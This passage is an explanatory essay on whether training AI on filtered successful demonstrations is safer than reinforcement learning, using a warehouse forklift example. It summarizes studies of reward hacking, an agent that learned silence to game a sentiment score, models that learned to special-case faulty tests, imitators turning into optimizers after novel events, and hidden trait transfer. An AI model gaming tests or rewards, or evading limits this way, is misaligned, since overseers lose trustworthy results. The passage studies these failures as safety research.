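They attributed the eventual fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. If a score were just the true value plus well-behaved random noise, selecting on it would partly select for noise, but the true value would keep rising. The fall shows that the relationship between the score and the true value changes at high scores. For instance, longer answers might be better within the ordinary range of lengths but not beyond it. Best-of-n has this problem too, so the experiments support Jenner's point that filtering isn't immune.

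Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under common conditions the true value changes direction at most once as best-of-n gets stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. In the warehouse, it can fall throughout when the drivers who clear obstacles are also the slowest. Khalaf and colleagues also found that a version of best-of-n with a random number of draws almost exactly reproduces the exponential reweighting. At the same average reward, the two methods' KL divergences differed by at most 0.007. They assumed scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, which in practice means converting scores to ranks, and this removes outliers like Chan's bad sentence.

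Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons as training data for the scores. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The same law fitted best-of-n and exponential reweighting almost equally well. Since M counts only through its logarithm, strong optimization needs enormously more data to be worthwhile. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 justifies only about 6 more units of KL divergence, and keeping the top half uses 0.69 in total. That is encouraging for light filters, although the theory assumes that true values follow a bell curve and so leaves out rare disasters.

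Aouad and colleagues simulated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by reweighting samples, and left training actual policies for future work. So the 2025 and 2026 results mostly compare filtering with idealized reinforcement learning, and real training can differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proved that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always best for best-of-n, but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports that the usual training algorithms still move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does.

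### Whose runs get the score

In all of these experiments the score applies to a model's own outputs, whereas the warehouse's filter scores only human jobs. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Shlegeris's post, suggested the same arrangement as an alternative to RLHF. He proposed applying the reward to existing text, or to examples from people or weaker models, so that a very capable model can never manipulate its raters. Much of that feedback would concern things the model wouldn't have done, so it would probably take more feedback to get the same effect. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to manipulate a score on purpose, and warned that their laws might not hold for models that could.

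The faulty stopwatch from earlier stops when a driver sets the pallet down in front of the shelf. Suppose drivers do this once in a million jobs and it takes three minutes off the recorded time. As with fires, keeping the faster half at most doubles that rate on average. Reweighting with β = 1.3, the strength that doubles the share of skipped checks, raises it to about 9 in a million. With β = 0.2, it rises to more than a quarter of all jobs.

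## Will a model trained on successes still act like a person in new situations?

The 1/q limit applies to the recordings that a filter keeps, but a robot trained on them will also meet situations that no recording shows, such as a person lying in the aisle. The closeness view depends on the robot acting as a person would in those situations. The robot might instead learn a simpler pattern that fits the recordings as well as human behavior does. It might also assign a little probability to actions no person would take, which a later round of optimization could exploit.

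### Is "do it well" simpler than "do it like a person"?

David Krueger raised the first worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a flexible model that learns to copy their decisions will probably learn to plan too, but it is unlikely to plan exactly as people do. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, and the model learns to plan without that limit. Suppose a driver wants to shelve the current pallet quickly. A model that plans further ahead might try to make all future deliveries quick as well, perhaps by keeping people out of the aisles.

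Krueger was quite uncertain how much this mattered, and noted that small errors in copying people might be harmless. In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a reader argued that if a capable judge can't tell the imitator's actions from the human's, the imitator can't be seizing control of the lab, because the human isn't. Krueger replied that nobody was likely to have such a judge in time, and that a preference for simplicity favors a planning process over a lookup table.

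Cohen and Hutter's version of the worry is that a learner might treat some of its recordings as examples of optimal action, because "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a person would". It would then act optimally in similar contexts, which typically means taking control of anything that could interfere with X.

They make two replies. First, a learner has to explain its whole dataset, and "people act like people in most contexts and like perfect optimizers in a few" would be an oddly complicated explanation. Second, no human action has ever been optimal in the sense the argument needs. Even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from an agent that first takes over the world to make sure the wording is right.

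Cohen and Hutter concede that the first reply would not hold if every action in the dataset were optimal, because the dataset would then contain no ordinary human behavior for the learner to explain. They doubt that anyone could build such a dataset, because people generally can't recognize which actions are optimal.

An outcome filter can favor skipped checks without recognizing them, because it only measures how long each job takes. Suppose the warehouse keeps the faster half of its 1,000 jobs, and in the worst case 50 of those 500 skip the check at the blind corner. The 450 jobs with a check are strong evidence against the hypothesis that drivers always do whatever is fastest at the corner, apart from a 1% rate of slips. The hypothesis that drivers skip the check one time in ten predicts the 500 jobs better by a factor of about 2^2,756. "Always fastest" would therefore need a description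 about 2,756 bits shorter to be preferred, which seems out of reach. But if the warehouse keeps only the fastest twentieth, all 50 remaining jobs skip the check, and nothing in the data counts against "always fastest".

The drivers who clear obstacles are a harder case for light filters. In the full set, 100 drivers delay their own job to help others, which is strong evidence against the hypothesis that drivers never do so. If those are the 100 slowest jobs, dropping the slowest tenth removes all of that evidence. That hypothesis then fits the remaining 900 jobs perfectly, and it is probably simpler than the truth. The robot's training data no longer contains the best evidence that a driver would stop for a person lying in the aisle.

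So a filter can weaken Cohen and Hutter's first reply by removing the recordings that distinguish people from something simpler, even if the remaining actions aren't all optimal. Slow recordings often show that difference. Losing them should matter most for a model that learns from the recordings alone, because a model that had already learned about people from a lot of human text would have other evidence.

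Their second reply survives the filter almost untouched, since dropping jobs can't add a takeover to recordings that contain none.

### Some successes are luck

Recordings of successes also don't always show the best action, because some of them succeeded by chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a gambling game with three actions. Of the runs that earned a reward of 1, a third used one action and two thirds used another. A model that imitates those runs keeps using both actions, however much data it has.

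*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example of how little a filter can achieve. One option succeeds 49.5% of the time, another succeeds 50.5% of the time, and the demonstrators choose each one half the time. A model that imitates only the successes picks the better option 50.5% of the time. This raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. It would take about 230 rounds of perfect filtering to reach a model that chooses the better option 99% of the time.

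Russo proved that this caution is general. To a first approximation, imitating successes gives the largest improvement of any policy within a certain chi-squared divergence of the demonstrators, and the data determine the size of that divergence. In every situation, the relative improvement equals the distance the policy moves, so a filter that hardly helps also hardly changes behavior. A limit on chi-squared divergence still allows the policy to drop some actions altogether, which fits what happened to the drivers who clear obstacles. Russo also warns that using a threshold to turn a continuous score into pass or fail, as the speed filter does, can make the improvement larger but risks pulling the model away from the true objective.

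Luck also lets filtering make a single choice more than 1/q times as likely. The limit applies to whole jobs, but drivers choose step by step, and chance decides some of what happens in between. Suppose a fallen pallet blocks the aisle in 20 of the 1,000 jobs. In 19 of them, the driver takes the long way round and finishes in the slower half. In the other, the driver squeezes past along the pedestrian walkway and finishes in the faster half. Drivers use the walkway in 0.1% of all jobs and 0.2% of the kept ones, which is the most the limit allows. But when a pallet blocks the aisle, drivers use the walkway in 5% of all jobs and 100% of the kept ones.

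But in the only kept job with a blocked aisle, the driver used the walkway, so a perfect imitator uses the walkway whenever the aisle is blocked. The filter removed most of the recordings with fallen pallets, but pallets still block the aisle in 2% of jobs. The robot therefore drives on the walkway in 2% of its jobs, 20 times as often as the drivers did.

The general rule follows from Russo's definition of the policy that imitates successes:

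π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s),

where π₀ is the demonstrators' policy, V(s) is their chance of success from situation s, and Q(s, a) is their chance of success after taking action a there. An action can become up to 1/V(s) times as common in that situation. Half of all jobs succeed, but only one in 20 does once the aisle is blocked. A filter that is light on average is therefore strict wherever success is rare, and those are often the situations in which people face the worst temptations.

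The problem disappears when nothing depends on chance. Russo gives text generation as an example, because each new word is just added to the text so far. A language model that writes an answer keeps the limit of 1/q, while a forklift or an agent that deals with other people may not. The warehouse could restore the limit by comparing jobs only with others in the same circumstances, though this works only for circumstances that somebody thought to sort by. If it kept the faster 10 of the 20 jobs with blocked aisles, a perfect imitator would use the walkway in one in ten jobs with blocked aisles, or 0.2% of all jobs.

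### What an imitator can't rule out

The second worry arises when another process optimizes an imitator. Cohen and colleagues studied agents that seek reward while a KL penalty keeps them close to a predictive model of people. The designers want the agents to stay close to the people themselves, and staying close to the model doesn't guarantee that.

KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. If a shop is near the station and the station is near the park, the shop can't be far from the park, but two small KL divergences don't guarantee a small third one. KL(P‖Q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's, so it is infinite if any outcome with positive probability under P has zero probability under Q.

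Suppose forklift drivers never push a fire door open with the forks, but the imitator does so with probability 0.001. KL(drivers‖imitator) is then only about 0.001, so training does little to correct the error. An agent that does it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.014 from the imitator, but an infinite one from the drivers.

A careful imitator will leave probability on such acts. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every possible computer program as a model of the demonstrator. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every additional bit of length, then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the recordings. (This is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal that no computer can run exactly.)

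Their main theorem concerns the first time that some event happens, such as the first snow in the loading dock. Any program that models the drivers well can be extended with the instruction "if it has ever snowed in the dock, do whatever scores highest." It never snowed in the recordings, so the longer program predicts them exactly as well as the original, and they can't favor one over the other. If the addition takes 30 bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^−30, or about a billionth, of the original's weight. The same holds for every other program, so the imitator places at least about a billionth of its total weight on programs in which drivers become ruthless optimizers when it snows.

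An agent can exploit that sliver. After the first snow, it can switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking at a cost of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats. It pays this once, however long it goes on afterward. In general, for some policy with a value above v,

KL divergence from the imitator (in bits) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ).

Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the agent's goal, E is the new event, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The bound holds even if the demonstrators would never behave this way. The agent can also imitate people perfectly until a suitable event occurs, then use its whole KL budget.

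More recordings help by making new events harder to describe, but this happens very slowly. After 900,000 jobs, "the millionth job" is still a new event with a very short description. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The KL budget that is safe against this kind of switch can therefore barely grow with the data. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

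### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether real models have this weakness, Cohen and colleagues had a language model, Mixtral, continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. An agent played the teacher, and its reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored from 0 to 1 by a sentiment model. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (pieces of words), and the agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation, measured from the original Mixtral.

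They first tried the standard fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They then switched to a hard budget, which is more robust than usual industry practice.

The agents learned to say nothing. When the student also said nothing, the sentiment model gave each silent turn a neutral score of 0.5. The agents used most of their budget establishing this pattern in the first few turns, and continuing it used very little more. With a budget of 20 nats, they also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more silent turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, they stayed silent less reliably.

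GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations and chose the better one.

| Comparison | Share judged better |
|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against the original model | 15.3% against 84.7% |
| 20-nat agent against the original model | 11.3% against 88.7% |
| 20-nat agent against the 10-nat agent | 17.7% against 82.3% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent could always do something that the original model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues found it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agents moved further from people than from the model of people. Doubling the length of the conversations with the same total budget didn't make silence rarer, and it made silence more common for the 20-nat agents, so a small divergence per token gives little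 assurance that an agent will act like a person.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence scored well because of a quirk in the reward, so the experiment didn't test whether optimal policies are generally simple. The resulting behavior was also rude rather than dangerous. But the agents did find a simple, inhuman habit to which the imitator gave some probability, and they easily exploited it.

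In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader suggested that an agent able to extrapolate rewards to a new situation could probably extrapolate normal behavior too. Another replied that rewards extrapolate further. A person might happily reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps that the person would never take. This difference favors filtered imitation, because a model that imitates the faster drivers is never given the score as a goal it could pursue in a new way.

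### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one from Cohen and Hutter's work on online imitation. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the demonstrator assigns, so it asks for help more often when those models disagree. If the true model of the drivers is among them, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the drivers do. Any policy within some KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the drivers, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. If drivers never open fire doors with the forks, the imitator gives this zero probability, and no finite budget permits it.

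In a toy example, an imitator made restaurant requests for three fussy clients, each of whom would quit if the requests stopped matching their tastes. It began with about half a million models of the human travel agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked the travel agent for help an average of about 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

This kind of imitator would suit a warehouse that filters its recordings. If the filter kept only one recording of a blocked aisle, several models of the drivers would remain plausible, and the imitator would call a driver instead of heading for the walkway. It would probably also call if a person were lying in the aisle. Filtering would increase the number of calls, because it leaves fewer recordings to settle disagreements between the models.

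But nobody knows how to build it at scale. The true demonstrator has to be among the models, which Cohen and Hutter admit is often unrealistic, and someone must choose how many models count as plausible. Their guarantee about disasters is also much weaker than a filter's limit of 1/q. If the demonstrators cause a disaster a million times less often, the filter's limit falls a millionfold, while theirs falls only with a power of the logarithm of that frequency.

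Other researchers have extended the idea of asking for help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, 2025) proved that a learner with a mentor can do well even when some mistakes are permanent, while needing help less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen (*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, 2026) applied the idea to an agent that seeks reward. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a huge loss is possible, so after a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from trying anything unfamiliar. When its expected reward drops too low, it hands control to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's own optimization never causes a simply describable kind of event that a mentor hasn't already caused. No computer can run their agent exactly, either. Plaut (*Learning When Not to Learn*, 2025) noted that a capable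 mentor can be expensive or impractical at scale, and studied agents that decline to act instead.

### Filtering recordings and filtering outputs

A warehouse can use its score to filter the recordings before training. Or it can train on all 1,000 jobs, have the model propose several complete plans for each new job, estimate their times in a simulator, and carry out the fastest. The two methods can be nearly the same in familiar situations, but they differ in new ones.

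If no driver ever opened a fire door with the forks, filtering the warehouse's recordings by score can't favor doing so. The imitator may still give it a small probability, but the filter doesn't select for it. The weakness is that the 1/q limit doesn't directly apply to situations missing from the recordings.

When the warehouse filters outputs, the score judges the model's own proposals, including the inhuman ones. In exchange, the limit holds in every situation, however new. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the relevant formula. If the model gives an output a probability of p, the best of n draws can be that output with a probability of at most

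1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is never more than n × p. If the model would open the fire door once in 10,000 jobs, picking the best of 100 plans raises this to at most 0.01, even if the simulator loves the idea.

A KL budget permits far more. Making that act certain requires a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, which is less than the smaller budget in the teacher experiment. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formula that puts the KL divergence of the best of 100 draws at no more than about 3.6 nats. An agent limited only by a KL budget of 3.6 nats could open the door 47% of the time.

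| KL divergence (nats) | Selection of outputs with that divergence | Highest probability under selection | Highest probability for an agent with that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | Keep the top half | 0.0002 | 0.11 |
| 3.6 | Best of 100 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 9.2 | Keep the top ten-thousandth | 1 | 1 |

The gap is widest for light filters. Keeping the top half of outputs at most doubles the risk, while an agent with the same KL divergence could multiply it by about 1,100. The theorem about new events is also much less of a concern for light filters. If the imitator assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to the hypothesis that drivers turn ruthless when it snows, keeping the top half of outputs raises that to at most two in a billion. A selector would need about a billion draws to make ruthless driving likely. Cohen and colleagues' result is therefore a serious objection to relying on a KL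 budget, but a weak one to light filtering.

Both kinds of filter still depend on how well the imitator generalizes. The limit on outputs is relative to what the model would do, so if the model does something once in 10,000 jobs that people never do, the limit still allows that rate to double. The choice of filter also affects what the model learns about people. Suppose a robot trained on all 1,000 jobs has learned enough about drivers' consideration for others to stop for a person in the aisle 90% of the time. If it picks the faster of two plans, and the simulator ignores the person, it will fail to stop up to 19% of the time. A robot trained only on the faster jobs, none of which show anyone stopping for someone else, might never stop.

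## What happened when filtered imitation was tried?

The limits on what a filter can do hold for perfect imitators, but real models copy imperfectly. In 2019, Carey ran the first direct test of filtered imitation, using three computer games and recordings of people playing them.

### Three games with flawed scores

Carey gave each game a score that differed from what the designer wanted, much as the warehouse's stopwatch does.

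| Game | Human recordings | Score | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each moment | Reach the finish line on the right-hand hill quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far a one-legged robot leans forward at the ankle | Keep hopping and cover a lot of ground |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, but without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

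Carey played the Mountain Car games by hand, made the Hopper recordings with a student volunteer in about four hours, and took the pinball games from a public dataset. For each game, Carey ranked the recordings by score, kept the top half, quarter, tenth or hundredth, and trained imitators on them with five random seeds. The paper's description of its methods gives a narrower range for the fraction kept, from 0.125 to 0.5. Carey compared these imitators with one trained on all the recordings and with a reinforcement learner trained to maximize the score.

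The reinforcement learners gamed the score in all three games, getting high scores but doing badly by the designer's standard. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The filtered imitators did better by the designer's standard in every game.

Filtering did much less well against pure imitation. It was clearly better only in Hopper, and only with the top 1% of the recordings, while the lighter filters hardly improved on imitating everything. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the filtered imitators did somewhat worse than the unfiltered one.

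The light filters were mostly harmless but also mostly useless, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a light filter can be both safe and useful. The one clear gain came at q = 0.01, where filtering can make a behavior up to 100 times as common, so we learn little about light filtering from it.

The filter worked best in Hopper, although Carey's theorems give filters a useful guarantee only in Video Pinball, where the hidden value can't be positive. Carey explains that the people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the filter selected better players. Laidlaw and colleagues later used this kind of correlation, between score and true value across ordinary human behavior, as a condition in their own guarantee.

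In Mountain Car, the score rose as the filter became stricter, even though the filtered cars did somewhat worse than the unfiltered one by the designer's standard. In Video Pinball, the score showed no clear trend.

Part of the trouble may be a shortage of data, since keeping the top 1% of 380 pinball games leaves about four for a deep neural network to learn from. Carey didn't train an imitator on four random games, which would have shown how much of the loss came from scarcity and how much from the flawed score. The games were also too simple to contain anything like a rare disaster. And because nothing kept the reinforcement learners close to human play, the experiment doesn't show how filtering compares with the penalized reinforcement learning that developers use for language models.

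A big advantage of Carey's study is that a game's designer can calculate the true value of every run, so Carey could measure what the score left out.

### What robots gain from a filter

Carey's filters helped little, but roboticists have since found much larger benefits from filters about as light. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) starts with demonstrations that all succeeded, though some are still bad examples for a robot to copy. For example, a person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its head, but the spoon is likely to slip when a robot tries it.

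The Demo-SCORE method trains a robot on all the demonstrations and lets it attempt the task at several stages of training. It then trains a small classifier to tell the robot's successful attempts from its failures, discards the human demonstrations that the classifier labels as failures, and retrains the robot on the rest.

On a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, average success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. Adding the robot's own successful attempts to the data without discarding any demonstrations gave an average of only 88.2%. Across the simulated tasks, the gains were 15 to 35 percentage points. On four tasks with a real robot, success rose by almost 30 points on average, with 30 trials per task. In a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans and delivering it, full success rose from 0% to 20%.

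For the square nut, Demo-SCORE discarded between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mix of good and bad ones. The fraction kept, q, was therefore between 0.33 and 0.84, so filtering could not have made any behavior in the data more than about three times as common.

This worked much better than Carey's light filters because it only had to bring the robots closer to what their teachers achieved, while Carey's filters had to push players beyond their teachers' average. Every demonstration succeeded, so a perfect imitator of the full set would also have succeeded nearly every time. The unfiltered robots must have failed mostly because they copied badly, and discarding what they couldn't copy reduced those failures.

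People who hold the closeness view can welcome this result. Those who hold the strict no-objective view have more reason to object to Demo-SCORE than to the warehouse's stopwatch, because Demo-SCORE chooses training data based on the results of the model's own attempts. This seems to violate Bengio and colleagues' rule that no consequence of running a predictor may affect its training.

Chen and colleagues warn that their filter may narrow the range of situations a robot has learned to handle. They recommend it for the final stage of training rather than pretraining, where variety helps. Their advice fits the worry about the person lying in the aisle, since a robot that first learned from varied recordings would have seen more of how people behave.

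In *Good in Bad (GiB)*, Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) tried to discard less data. They collected simulated demonstrations from an expert and from five people aged 31 to 61 with no gaming or technical background. Many of these demonstrations contained a faulty step. GiB cuts out the faulty steps and keeps the rest of each demonstration.

In simulation, average success over four tasks rose from 65% with all the data to 73% with GiB. Discarding every recording known to be bad gave 71%. On a real robot that had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and close it, GiB raised success from 15% to 70%. Discarding exactly the bad recordings left it at 15%, which suggests that the good steps in them were valuable, though another method that discards whole recordings reached 45%. Each figure comes from only 20 or 40 runs, so the exact gains are uncertain.

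Sojib and colleagues varied the number of discarded steps in the square-nut task, and performance was best when they discarded 40 out of roughly 140. Beyond that, the loss of useful data outweighed the benefit of filtering.

GiB discards the steps that look least like the majority, on the assumption that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. It is not an outcome filter, because it never checks whether a step worked. Discarding unusual steps keeps the robot close to typical human behavior but risks removing good behavior that is rare. In the warehouse, GiB might well discard data from the drivers who clear obstacles, because they make up only a tenth of the total. In one coffee-making recording, the GiB score jumped when the robot nudged a coffee pod upright, an unusual but useful recovery. Sojib and colleagues suggest that later versions should detect such recoveries and learn from them.

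Sojib and colleagues mention unsafe behavior as a reason to filter, but they report only success rates, as do Chen and colleagues. An arm that knocked something over on its way to the drawer would presumably still count as successful. Figure's 40% gain in throughput doesn't measure this kind of harm either. The robot results are therefore good evidence that filtering makes robots more capable, but almost no evidence about whether it makes them less safe.

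### Honest answers that teach cheating

Researchers have looked more directly at what gets past a filter in work with language models. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a forum post (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025), describes a model that cheated more after training on examples that contained no cheating.

The task was to write short programs that passed a set of tests, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the program had to find the smallest of three numbers, but one test listed 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. The only way to pass every test was to cheat by adding a special case for the wrong one.

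The experiment had three steps:

1. The experimenters told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It did so in 28% of its answers.
2. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any cheating that remained. They also searched the set by hand and found two or three cheats that an AI judge had missed. This left 146 honest answers.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers, after deleting the instruction to cheat from the prompts.

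The fine-tuned model then cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the experimenters kept the instruction in the training prompts, fine-tuning on the same filtered answers made cheating less common.

That comparison matters for the case against filtering because the filter was the same in both versions, so the change of prompt, not the filter, raised the rate of cheating. Readers of the post recognized a trick in which developers collect answers under a special prompt and train on them without it, to make the prompted behavior the default. Here the behavior survived even though the filter had removed every visible instance of it.

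The model's written reasoning probably caused much of the effect. The filter didn't judge the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that half of the honest answers came with reasoning that mentioned the tests, and 32% with a stated intention to pass them. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered a workaround for the faulty test and then wrote an honest program. A model that learns to think this way may sometimes carry out the workaround. Several readers suggested testing this explanation by training on the programs alone, and the experimenters agreed that this would be valuable.

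The experimenters also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot before this training. In every case, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

The post also reports that training on the honest answers without the instruction to cheat produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on nothing but cheats. This result is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader objected, the ordinary training kept that instruction in its prompts, so the model could learn to cheat only when told to.

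A perfect imitator of 146 honest answers would never cheat, but the model generalized from those answers to behavior that wasn't in them, so the bounds on filtering don't describe what happened. In the comments on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, one reader attributed this to a difference between training and testing, because the filter removes all the cheating from the training data but the test lets the model cheat.

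The result might carry over to human demonstrators, because it doesn't require the teacher and the student to be the same model. Suppose the warehouse pays a bonus for fast jobs while it records its drivers, and then drops every job with a skipped check. The remaining recordings still show drivers who race toward the blind corner and brake at the last moment, and a robot trained on them may learn to race without always learning to brake. But forklift recordings don't include the driver's thoughts, and thoughts seem to have mattered in the experiment, which covered only programming problems and a multiple-choice version of them. The experimenters thought this mechanism was almost certainly not why the leading models of 2025 cheated.

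Changing the prompt can also help. A 2026 follow-up by the same team, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, collects answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior and trains on them as if the prompts had allowed it. This reduced several kinds of cheating, including writing special cases to pass faulty tests, even though the training signal still mistakenly rewarded them. By analogy, a warehouse operator should probably worry about the conditions under which people made the recordings at least as much as about the filter.

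### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Filters can also miss things that no reader could find. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, and in *Nature* in 2026, that language models pass on traits through data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, a "teacher" model with a trait such as a preference for eagles writes lists of numbers. The experimenters filter out anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student then names eagles more often when asked for its favorite animal. The same method transmitted misaligned behavior.

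*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, September 2026) repeated the animal experiment with 10,000 filtered examples per teacher. It confirmed the effect and also found it for actors, politicians and chess moves. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such preference. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling one teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, so a filter that inspected the lists would have had very little signal to use.

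But the effect was weaker in Gemma, a Google model, and almost absent in the French model Ministral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favorite animal.

The increase for Trump is about 1,300-fold, but this doesn't violate the 1/q limit, because the limit compares the filtered data with the demonstrator, and here the demonstrator was a teacher with a strong preference for Trump. The student became more like its teacher than one would guess from the data. Subliminal learning therefore casts more doubt on the idea that a filter can correct for a bad demonstrator than on the idea that light filtering keeps an imitator close to a good one.

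*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* explains how the numbers can carry the trait when the teacher got it from a prompt. Take the original model, give it some candidate prompt, and measure how badly it predicts the teacher's lists. Its average penalty is

constant + KL(teacher's lists ‖ lists under the candidate prompt).

The second term is zero only if the candidate prompt leads to the same lists as the teacher's prompt. Under mild conditions, only the teacher's own prompt does that, so with enough data the lists identify the prompt. In 18 of 20 attempts, a search based on this idea found a prompt that named the right animal. The search also worked on some data from which ordinary students had learned nothing about the animal.

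Whether a student picks up the trait depends on how it is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. In one Qwen experiment, the share of answers that named wolves was 8.9% before fine-tuning. It peaked at 50.4% with rank 32 and fell back to 10.3% with rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and it largely disappeared when the student's system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing.

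Others disagree that LoRA fully explains the effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* produced it in models that had seemed immune by training only the part of the model that represents individual words. The 2026 post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* argues that, with the right training settings, the effect appears whatever the size of the LoRA add-on. So a developer can't rely on the effect being absent, but there is little reason to think it is strong in ordinary training.

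Traits may also fade over repeated rounds of imitation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models on each other's outputs and found that seven traits decayed or held steady, except in rare runs where a trait grew stronger and the model's writing got worse.

The mathematical explanation doesn't apply when the teacher is a person, because it assumes that the teacher is the student's own base model under a different prompt. In experiments with number lists, the effect is also most reliable when teacher and student come from the same model. But *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking answers to open-ended questions passed on a teacher's preferences to models from three different families. The answers still contained faint associations with the preferred person or place, which readers would easily overlook. Sometimes the student picked up a different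 preference from the teacher's, as when data from a teacher that admired Stalin produced a student that admired Lenin.

People's writing is full of such associations, so a filter that removes only open expressions of a trait will probably leave some of the trait behind. This is another reason to filter by driver instead of by job. If one driver rams shelves on purpose, dropping all of that driver's jobs would be safer than dropping only the ones with a rammed shelf.

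### When people write the examples and a model picks them

In subliminal learning, the trait comes from the model that wrote the data, but a trait can also come from the model that selects the data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali et al., 2026) describes a method for selecting preference pairs that can start from ordinary data written by people, such as StackExchange questions and answers. The trait then comes from the model whose scores decide which pairs to keep.

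*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) isolates this effect more cleanly. One copy of Qwen, with no particular preference, wrote number lists. Another copy, with a preference for cats, lions or pandas, judged which lists were better. Training on these judgments passed the judge's preference to the student, although the judge had written none of the lists, and the effect grew over repeated rounds.

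These results carry over to human demonstrations more easily than those of the original number experiments, because a warehouse could let an AI model choose among its drivers' recordings. In both experiments, however, the experimenters deliberately gave the selecting model the trait. A careful warehouse can select recordings by a simple measurement, such as time, instead of a model's judgment.

The effect seems weak when people do the selecting. In *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*, Stanford researchers trained four copies of a small Qwen model on the preferences of raters from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy learned from about 600 pairs of answers, all from conversations on neutral topics. They then compared the models' answers on international opinion surveys with those of people in each country.

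No model's opinions were reliably closer to those of its own raters' country than to those of the other countries. The British and American models were slightly closer to their own countries, and the Chilean and Mexican models were slightly further from theirs, but all four differences could have been due to chance. The raters did slightly affect the models' style. For example, the American model used more colons and the British model used more question marks. The study used a very small model and little data, so it could easily have missed a modest transfer of opinions.

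## When does a light filter stop being light?

A filter that runs once and keeps the faster half of the recordings can at most double any behavior's share. It seems harmless largely because, as Demski observes, it runs only once. If the warehouse runs it again, or many times within each job, the possible doublings multiply.

### How the doublings multiply

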